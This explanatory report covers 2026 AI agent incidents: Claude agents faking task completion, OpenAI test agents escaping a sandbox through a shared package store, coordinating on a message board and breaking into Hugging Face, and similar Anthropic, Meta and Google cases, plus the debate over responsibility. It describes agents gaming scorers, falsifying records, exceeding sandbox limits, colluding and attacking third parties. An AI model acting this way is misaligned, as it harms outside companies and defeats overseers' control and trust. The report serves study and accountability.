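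Schneier and Raghavan treat genie behaviour as a property of the model and harness together, and want testers to run the same model in several harnesses that allow it different amounts of freedom. Such tests would support the quality-control view if the same limits worked on successive models, and the rising-stakes view if stronger models got past limits that had held weaker ones. So far, though, the coefficient is a proposal with no formula or results.

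*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a more detailed account from daily use. He mostly used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on very hard tasks, and the agents often worked alone for long periods. They frequently stopped early and reported that they had finished. To prevent this, he set up the harness so that an agent could end a session only by producing a fixed sentence stating that it had completed a checklist. Agents sometimes produced the sentence without doing the work. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

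Greenblatt saw fewer cases of what Anthropic calls "overeagerness", which includes using credentials without permission, deleting files and crossing security boundaries. He suspects a common cause. If graders cannot easily check a task during training, a model that only appears to succeed may still earn the reward, and the habit carries over into deployment. He does not think the models have coherent hostile goals or intend sabotage. He acknowledges that his evidence is his own experience with an unusual workload, and he could not always tell whether a model was misaligned or not capable enough.

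### Many copies of one model

Two employees given the same ambiguous instruction may understand it differently, and one may notice the other's mistake. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model has less of this protection. The copies share parameters, so the same unusual situation can lead many of them to the same wrong action, even though their outputs vary with random token sampling.

Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one company a day has a failure, and the chance that ten or more have one on the same day is about one in nine million. Now suppose instead that the only failures come from a flaw all the agents share. One day in 1,000, a common event triggers it at all 1,000 companies, such as a change to a popular cloud service. The average number of failures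 per day is the same, but recovery is much harder when every customer needs the same engineers at once.

Flaws shared by an agent and its reviewer can also weaken checks. Greenblatt used separate copies of a model to review agents' work. The reviews helped, but the first agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that failed work had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. The copies' failures are not independent, so a second copy adds less protection than its error rate suggests. A spending limit in ordinary code does not have this weakness because it does not rely on the agent's write-up.

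Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that nuclear safety rules are a poor model for AI because radioactive material stays put, while AI capabilities can spread around the world in seconds. Fixes can also spread quickly. When Railway added a delay to deletions through its API, it protected every customer, whichever model their agents used. A company that hosts a model can also withdraw it from everyone at once, though it cannot recall downloaded copies. The evidence for simultaneous failure is weaker than for the other mechanisms, since the deletions at Replit and PocketOS each involved one customer.

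### The arithmetic of expected harm

The mechanisms affect different parts of one formula:

expected harm = number of actions × failure rate × average loss per failure.

Wider use increases the number of actions agents take, while wider access and less frequent checks increase the average loss. A persistent agent can also increase the loss by entering systems its owner did not mean it to reach. Better models reduce the failure rate. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates.

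| | Earlier agents | Later agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times as many |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | a tenth |
| Failures per day | 10 | 100 | 10 times as many |
| Average loss per failure | $100 | $500 | 5 times as large |
| Expected harm per day | $1,000 | $50,000 | 50 times as large |

The later agents are ten times as reliable but do fifty times as much harm in total. To keep the total at $1,000, the failure rate would have to fall 500-fold. Yet the expected harm per action has halved, from ten cents to five. A customer who pays for each action gets a safer product, and if each action is as useful as before, total benefits have grown a hundredfold and harm fiftyfold. Both camps can therefore describe the same figures accurately. The total matters more to people who bear the losses without getting the benefits.

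Capping the loss from each failure can reduce the total considerably, especially if a few failures account for most of the harm. Suppose 99 of the 100 daily failures cost $100 each and the last costs $40,100, which gives the same $500 average. If a permission or spending limit caps each failure at $1,000, the daily total falls from $50,000 to $10,900, so harm has grown about elevenfold instead of fiftyfold. Harm still grows with the number of failures, because the cap applies to each one separately. A circuit breaker that stops all the agents when the day's losses reach $2,000 would limit the growth to twofold, however many actions they attempt, but would also stop their useful work for the rest of the day.

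This supports the quality-control view well, as long as the caps hold. A refund tool can enforce a dollar limit because it handles the money, but the harm from a published accusation or a break-in at another company is much harder to cap. A circuit breaker has to measure losses as they happen, and the owner of a lost file may not notice for weeks. An agent persistent enough to find a way around a cap also brings back the large losses the cap was meant to prevent.

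### Better models and fewer mistakes

The failure rate might fall fast enough to outweigh everything else in the formula. More capable models generally make fewer mistakes and understand requests better. The Princeton reliability study found that the newest models broke fewer rules, and Anthropic's tests have found much less unsafe behaviour in some newer Claude models than in earlier ones. Schneier and Raghavan overstate the problem when they write that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. One of their examples is an agent that buys a coffee plantation when someone asks for coffee, which a current model is very unlikely to do.

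Greenblatt replies that, in his experience, models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that people give harder tasks to better models. This argument doesn't depend on models misunderstanding people. A company that tests each new model on the same tasks may measure a steady improvement that its customers don't experience. In Greenblatt's own comparison, Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 but cheated much more. He had started giving agents harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, so the comparison illustrates both his argument and the difficulty of proving it. Tasks that are impossible to complete honestly are the extreme case of hard tasks.

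Understanding what people want may not be enough either, because it prevents harm only if it affects what the agent does. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had followed all his instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. Another agent built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer and showed him a sample without mentioning the problem, but identified it as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. In both cases the model could recognise the fault, but this did not affect its behaviour until someone asked.

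Even so, Greenblatt expects progress. He gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced on tasks equally close to the models' limits, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thinks it very likely that similar problems will persist on work that experts find hard to check. This fits the quality-control side's market argument, since companies have the most reason to fix failures that customers notice. He also guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview behaved somewhat better overall but might do worse things in the most extreme cases. If so, the failure rate could fall while the average loss rises.

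Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that current techniques can reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. They also judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a large-scale loss of human control, although they were improving in relevant areas. The first finding supports concern about agents already in use, while concern about loss of control rests on a forecast.

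### Access as a human choice

Companies don't have to give an agent an administrator's login. If the average loss grows because they grant wider access, the quality-control view can attribute that growth to management decisions. Mitchell and her colleagues would agree that people have a choice, since they ask developers not to build fully autonomous agents, which would be pointless if developers had no choice.

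However, companies have a predictable incentive to remove human checks, which makes the practice hard to prevent. A company that removes them can finish work sooner and charge less, which pushes competitors to do the same. Some of the losses fall on people outside the company, like the gym member whose place the agent cancelled, so the company has less reason to be careful than if it bore them all. Decisions that make sense for each company can therefore add up to more harm than anyone would have chosen. Liability rules and mandatory limits could change those incentives and slow the growth in harm, even if models kept improving.

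An agent may gain more access than people chose to grant it, as the PocketOS agent did when it found the stray token. A more capable agent is more likely to find such a token, or a flaw in the software that enforces permissions, so the same permissions can carry more risk with a better model.

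## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found stray credentials and flaws in the software meant to contain the agents, and used both to break into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents broke in while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the dates and technical facts come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on August 26. METR's study with Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared the same day.

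The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. It proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target system. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct access to the internet, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers and many agents shared.

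### Notes in a package store, May to July 7

The events that led to the break-in began two months earlier, during training. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required online documents and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked Artifactory to try to get online. The attack failed but left a file there.

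On May 12 another agent was missing a file of protein data. It reasoned that other agents might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the package store into an improvised message board. They did not need to exploit a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

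By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory through a flaw that its developer, JFrog, did not know about. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, so it continued.

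Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and it stopped working. While investigating on July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, set up a replacement, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaws it had found. It also reported the vulnerability to JFrog. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it on June 27. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

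### The intrusion of July 10 to 13

Agents got back onto the internet early on July 8 through another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board. According to METR, the board had roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

Some of these agents guessed that Hugging Face might host data or solutions related to their tasks. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and by the afternoon they were running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrative control in several clusters (groups of machines that work together). METR estimated that about 700 agents took part.

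Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. The company reported about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Whose systems | What the agents reached | What they did not reach or change, according to OpenAI |
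|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 server processes that handle datasets, internal credentials, some private data and four private code repositories | Released software. The agents proposed a code change, but it never went into a release |
| OpenAI | Artifactory and, on July 19, part of the research cloud, where they read 956 stored passwords and other secrets | Customer data and products |
| Other companies | One user's account at an unnamed company, and one customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud provider | The two companies' own platforms |

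The July 19 activity in OpenAI's cloud came after the Hugging Face intrusion and was not part of it. It included agents running on a different internal model reusing material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory.

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity in its own systems. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already done so, which was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

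OpenAI made its role public on July 21, when it announced that an agent had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026). By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used the main model or closely related models, and on July 25 it stopped training them. It then found another copy of a related model still running and shut it down on July 29. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), published the same day, contrasted the two companies' openness. OpenAI published its full report four weeks later.

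### Missed warnings and missing safeguards

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the break-in. A team saw the forbidden behaviour on May 26, responders connected it to ExploitGym on June 27, and on July 5 the company knew that agents had taken over one of its servers. Each time, stopping the tests until the agents had no shared route out would have prevented what followed. That would have required someone with the authority to stop the tests and a rule about when to do so, but no new research. OpenAI is now writing such rules and concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

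OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitoring software reads a model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the estimate is better evidence that this incident was detectable than that the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

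The company had also switched off several safeguards for the test. OpenAI's products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and they give the agent a system prompt with instructions to stay within bounds. Customers can also have a second model review commands that need extra permission. OpenAI left these out to measure the most its models could do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it left the sandbox and network controls as the main protection against agents that OpenAI had asked to find security flaws.

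Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and system prompt used in ChatGPT. In experiments it describes as preliminary, OpenAI found a similar drop with Codex, to less than 1% of the original rate. The second-model review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

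The 100-fold result is the best evidence in the report for the quality-control view. If the same model behaves so differently inside different software, its developer has a powerful means of control that it chose not to use. However, a model can ignore a system prompt, and OpenAI does not separate the prompt's effect from the harness's. The instructions in July already told agents to use only the specified flaw, and many of them worked hard to get around that rule.

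A hundredfold reduction may also leave too much risk when thousands of agents run at once. If it applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined. Seven could be enough to start an attack, because one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with all the others.

Shared access is a more familiar fault. The agents needed to fetch packages from Artifactory, but they did not need to leave messages there for one another. Removing the shared login in July did not solve this, because the new message board worked with only the permissions an agent needed to install software. As METR understands it, Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI could have given each agent its own copy of the packages, and it eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment.

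Hugging Face had a similar weakness. According to noze, one of its shared credentials carried full administrative rights, which gave far more access than any single task required. OpenAI was also slow to patch at least one machine. On July 19 agents took control of it through an operating-system flaw that was already public.

### Training that rewarded breaking the rules

The agents were able to get out because those controls were missing. To find out why they tried, OpenAI examined the main model's training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour.

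In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. Instead, the agent found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time and also received a reward.

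OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the main model and found that out-of-bounds probing became more common as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. The boat in CoastRunners had also learned to score points by an unintended route, but it could only circle inside a game, while these agents could apply what they had learned to any computer they could reach.

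A supporter of the quality-control view can reply that a training task with a loophole is a manufacturing defect. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says that infrastructure faults and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended way. If other developers have the same difficulty, better checking will reduce the number of faulty tasks, but some will get through and teach the model to break rules. How much this matters depends on whether later training can remove the habit. OpenAI plans to penalise such behaviour during training, but its August report does not include results that would settle the question.

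The agents also found previously unknown vulnerabilities. After discovering the takeover on July 5, OpenAI responded as a competent security team usually does. It revoked credentials, closed the known holes, rebuilt the server and restarted. The agents were online again within about a day of the restart, as the rising-stakes view predicts for persistent agents.

But OpenAI had repaired the flaws without changing the arrangement that made them dangerous. It reconnected agents that were good at finding security flaws to a large, complicated program with its own internet connection. Strict isolation is an old method, and OpenAI does not report that the agents defeated it. OpenAI's conclusions partly support both sides. It calls basic measures such as least privilege "as vital as ever", but it warns against assuming that any one control will hold and wants several independent controls for each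 purpose. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

The main model in the attack complicates the claim that danger grows with capability. It was a research prototype about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Those shares do not show which model was more likely to misbehave, because the published reports do not give the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI launched. If the prototype was more likely to join in, the cause may have been a particular training choice, which a company can reconsider without giving up on more capable models.

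### Why impossible tasks and persistence matter together

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks supplied the remaining 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. Even 30% would be about 270 tasks, roughly 70 more than models have failed to solve. If the estimate is right, some of the recorded successes on ExploitGym must have come from unintended routes.

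Impossible tasks are more dangerous when the agent is persistent, because it runs out of legitimate ideas and keeps going. An agent that soon gives up on an impossible task will do little harm. A persistent agent with a solvable task is also not very dangerous, because it stops when it finds the answer.

The more attempts an agent makes, the more likely it is that one will go out of bounds, as with the agent that tries 50 routes around a control. Rewarding persistence in training increases the number of attempts, and rewarding out-of-bounds behaviour makes each attempt more likely to do so. An impossible task increases both the number of attempts and the risk of each, because an agent that has run out of legitimate options is more likely to try others.

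OpenAI's findings fit this explanation. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. The company had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its commercial products do. OpenAI does not fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of time, which is hard to do because an agent with an unsolvable task also works for longer.

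The message board was a third factor, because agents no longer had to find a way out by themselves. With tens of thousands of agents running, at least one was likely to make a discovery that any given agent was very unlikely to make, and the board made it available to hundreds. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

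Testers can remove tasks they know are impossible, limit the number of attempts, and reward an agent for reporting that it cannot finish. Impossible tasks are harder to screen out of ordinary work, because customers often ask for things an agent cannot do with the access they have given it. The PocketOS agent faced such a task when its credential did not match. A commercial agent should therefore be able to stop and report failure, even though customers tend to prefer one that keeps trying.

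### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and the contents of the message board. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers warn that they may have missed errors or deception in its analysis. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the study.

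They concluded that the agents knew Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts appeared in some transcripts but rarely changed what an agent did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. These chains of thought are better evidence than the confessions of the Replit and Cursor agents, because the models produced them before and during the actions, not in reply to an angry question. The chains of thought may still leave out some of what influenced the models.

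Most of the agents wanted information about how ExploitGym scored their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed this motive to 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, although the researchers did not check the classifications in detail. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the study reports that agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They did not simply use it, because they expected an automated scorer to examine how they had obtained the flag. They spent days on ways to deceive this scorer, including attempts to falsify their own records.

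METR believes OpenAI had not set up any such check. If so, the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks, and the attack on Hugging Face did not even improve their score. A capable agent can do serious damage because it misunderstands its situation, even when it knows its actions are forbidden.

The agreement with OpenAI excluded how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how OpenAI responded. It also excluded events before June 26 and after July 13. The evidence about missed warnings, faulty training rewards and the 100-fold reduction therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The first two are easier to believe because admitting them goes against OpenAI's interest. Independent testing would be more valuable for the 100-fold reduction, because that result reassures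 customers about OpenAI's products.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened, or about one in 23,500. By the rule of three, a company would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that rare.

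The tests ran in an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. When the models reached real systems, they mostly assumed the systems were part of a simulation. The models used basic techniques and did not have to break out of a sandbox.

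The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it continued the attack. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of business data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
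- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That description is fair for the open internet connection, which better checks would have caught. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the mistake. The newest model behaved best, which is some evidence that better models can reduce the danger. However, each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic cautions against firm conclusions.

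On August 6 Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular gave it internet access by mistake. *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* (Shepparton News, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered another company's internal systems. Irregular said the cause was the same test-environment fault that had affected others. The Anthropic and Meta cases are therefore not independent evidence that sandboxes are failing across the industry. They show that one contractor's error can affect several developers at once, and that models from different companies will attack real systems when such an error makes it possible.

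Google had three similar cases, which became public only in September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them, though Willison notes that Google had known since July. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google said it had seen no need to disclose the cases because the model caused no harm and stopped each time it determined that the company was real. If companies apply that standard, outsiders can't tell how many comparable incidents remain private.

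In early September, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki forum, and likened this to the Hugging Face attack. On September 25, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, which extended the known harm to the company's own customers.

The disclosure that matters most to the dispute came a day later. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents had escaped from a sandbox again the previous weekend. They escaped even though OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its test environments, knew in detail what had gone wrong before, and had good reason to take the problem seriously. The company paused training while it worked on the environments further.

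## The dispute over “rogue” agents and who is responsible, July to December 2026

Within days of OpenAI's announcement in July, some commentators were describing machines that had escaped their makers, while others, working from the same few facts, described a company that had run a dangerous test without proper containment. Much of the argument was about the word "rogue", which seems to put the blame on the agent. Politicians and newspapers also used the word. The dispute soon extended to what investigators should ask and which laws would help.

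### The case against OpenAI's management

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that no agent went rogue. A language model cannot break into anything without a harness, and OpenAI had connected a model without its usual anti-hacking guardrails to a harness equipped for hacking, then given the system a hacking test. The model produced an odd but rational plan, as language models often do. ExploitGym's creators had reported that agents frequently got in through a flaw other than the one they were given. In Newport's view, such a system is meant to get around network restrictions and break into servers.

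He blames the people who let it run unsupervised. He cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods" to catch up with Anthropic and had been warned that this could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". Staff were reportedly unsurprised when one happened.

The August reports, published after Newport wrote, weaken part of his account. He describes one system following one plan, but about 700 agents took part. They also broke OpenAI's instruction to use only the specified flaw, so they were not simply doing what they were built for. However, the reports strengthen his charge of carelessness, because they show that OpenAI had seen warning signs in May, June and early July.

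The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, focuses more on how OpenAI described the breach. OpenAI admitted lowering the guardrails, but attributed the breach mainly to models so capable and persistent that they broke out. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. She applies the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products. In her account, people who warned of superintelligence after the breach were repeating the company's story as much as those who admired the models. Klonick prefers the assessment of Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

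Klonick does not claim that OpenAI staged the breach, and a story about powerful models can also hurt the company. Scott Alexander notes in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that OpenAI paused training afterwards, which delays products. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026) reports that several experts thought the models had reached the level of risk that OpenAI's published policies call "critical", at which the company had promised to pause development. Klonick's main point, which doesn't depend on the company's motives, is that lawmakers may overlook an ordinary failure to contain a machine if they think the problem is its extraordinary power.

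By November several official inquiries were under way, and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) addressed the investigators directly in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. The essay accompanies their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which analyses the incident in terms of "AI model hazards". They define these as conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which companies can be held accountable. In safety engineering terms, these are closer to defects than to hazards.

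Nguyen and her co-authors count 64 days between May 26, when a team at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules, and July 29, when the company found the last copy of a related model still running. During that time, people at OpenAI decided not to stop a run and then to restart the tests. They argue that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it", because the company can reply that the behaviour was new and nobody anticipated it. Asking who approved the July 7 restart is more likely to produce a name and a document.

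That is good advice for an investigator, but the essay takes it too far when it describes model outputs as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". People at OpenAI designed the training, but none of them decided that agents should attack Hugging Face. Asking why the model behaved as it did can also lead back to management. When OpenAI examined the model's training, it found tasks that had rewarded agents for breaking rules. An investigator who looked only at the sandbox would miss them.

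Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. The September escape happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its test environments, which is some evidence that controlling the agents is harder than the list of missed warnings suggests. The escape does not refute the claim, because OpenAI has not reported that agents defeated strict isolation.

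Calling a failure ordinary can also serve a company's interests. When Anthropic described its own break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, it was admitting to a fault in a test environment that its customers never use, which would have worried them less than a fault in the model.

### Why others call the agents rogue

For *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Scientific American asked several experts whether "rogue" was the right word. Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it was not, because the agent did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was accurate if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended, which need not imply that the model had developed malicious goals. He also did not accept that the agent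 had just followed orders, because breaking into another firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

Hobbhahn used the word "rogue" but still held OpenAI responsible. "You have to be able to contain it," he said of companies that build AI. On this view, a company is responsible for what its agent does even if it did not order the action, much as a dog's owner is responsible if the dog bites someone.

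In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander acknowledges that the test was about hacking, that OpenAI had switched off some guardrails, and that the test environment may have been badly built, but he still considers this a misaligned AI going rogue. He answers the objection that the agent was only doing what it was told by arguing that researchers always expected misalignment to work that way. In their best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible follows that instruction and turns the entire world into paperclips, a disaster caused by what the instruction left out.

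Critics came to think that language models had made this story obsolete, because a model that predicts human text will mostly imitate people, including decent people. Alexander answers that companies now also train models by rewarding success at tasks such as coding and hacking. He expects this to produce models that pursue success in ways their creators did not intend. OpenAI's August report described training tasks that had rewarded rule-breaking, which gave his argument some support. It also showed that the agents' instructions did rule out the attack, although Alexander had conceded that they did not.

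Alexander mentions a stricter definition by the writer Samuel Hammond, who considers an AI truly rogue only if it has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. An AI that falls short of this is only misbehaving, and Alexander puts the Hugging Face incident in that category. Woodward, Hobbhahn and Hammond agree on most of the facts but define "rogue" differently, so readers learn very little from a headline that uses the word without defining it.

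Ajeya Cotra had more information than any of these commentators because she was one of the investigators on the METR and Redwood study. She began it expecting to find that a few agents had broken out separately in search of answer keys, and wrote afterwards that she had been wrong about the scale of the breakouts, the communication between agents and their aim. Two other findings surprised her. Agents volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk but could help others to cheat, and some ended their runs early as a result. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small tests of a way to fool the automated scorer, but they also falsified the record that a human investigator would read.

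Cotra compared the incident with the reward hacking that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened answer files. She judged that the incident was more than halfway from that behavior to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. She thought agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside such a company within another six months, by about the end of February 2027. She also feared that later agents would hide their tracks better and that people might not get another warning as clear.

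Her surprise is good evidence that the public account in July was badly incomplete, but weaker evidence that the behaviour was new, since some of OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May. The "halfway" estimate is a personal judgement about how ambitious, deceptive and well coordinated the agents were, which nobody has a scale for measuring. Her forecast is more useful because events can prove it wrong.

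The harm that Hugging Face disclosed was limited, which some people found reassuring. Alexander argues against the economist Tyler Cowen that a mild first case does not show that the danger is mild. He points out that a cancer may first appear as a slight cough, and that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain. The cancer comparison is fair as a reply, but doctors know that cancers grow because they have seen millions of them. Nobody has a comparable record for agents, so the claim that later failures will be worse needs its own evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also predicts worse failures, on the grounds that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them.

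### Human words for machines

At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a summary of the incident, which millions of people may have read as a kind of epic. It described three secret "AI civilizations" that arose at OpenAI, each from the remains of the last. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the summary "dangerously misleading", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reprinted and endorsed the core of Seth's argument in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

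Seth objects to phrases such as agents that "became giddy with excitement", "desperately wanted" something or "died trying". He writes that agents are software and do not experience time, feel emotions, think or want. He argues that such language draws attention away from lax sandboxing, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Jared Kubin, an investor whom Marcus quotes, illustrates the point about sandboxing. He says that what Patel called civilisations were agents writing text files to a shared drive, which OpenAI could have prevented with basic file permissions.

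Seth is right about "giddy" and "died", which suggest experiences that nobody observed. His objection to words like "assumed" is less convincing. METR reports that agents expected a scorer to check their methods. Unlike "giddy", "expected" describes a pattern that investigators can verify in the transcripts and use to make predictions. For example, the pattern suggests that many agents would have submitted their answers on the first night if OpenAI had convinced them that no such check existed.

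Seth also writes that agents follow their code just as water runs down a slope. But anyone who knows the shape of a slope can predict where the water will go, while OpenAI had all the code and still failed to predict the attack, because the behaviour came from training rather than from a line a programmer wrote. People who have to contain an agent need to anticipate what it will try next, which is hard to do without some talk of goals.

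But words about goals can also seem to explain more than they do. Cotra attributed altruism to the agents that risked their own tasks. OpenAI had trained its prototype to work well with other agents, which may be enough to explain the same behaviour. An investigator who accepts "altruism" as the explanation might never ask about that training.

### What an open door proves

Klonick ends her essay by saying that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She also allows that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, so she is not arguing that nothing new happened. Some readers do draw that conclusion, and Newport comes close to it when he tells the public that nothing fundamentally surprising occurred.

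The conclusion follows only if earlier models would have done much the same in the same environment. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, gave Scientific American a reason to doubt this. He called OpenAI's testing "totally normal" and said people in his field had done such tests for years, but he thought the models had since become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. His comparison is informal, because nobody outside the companies knows how well they isolated earlier tests or whether similar breaches went unnoticed.

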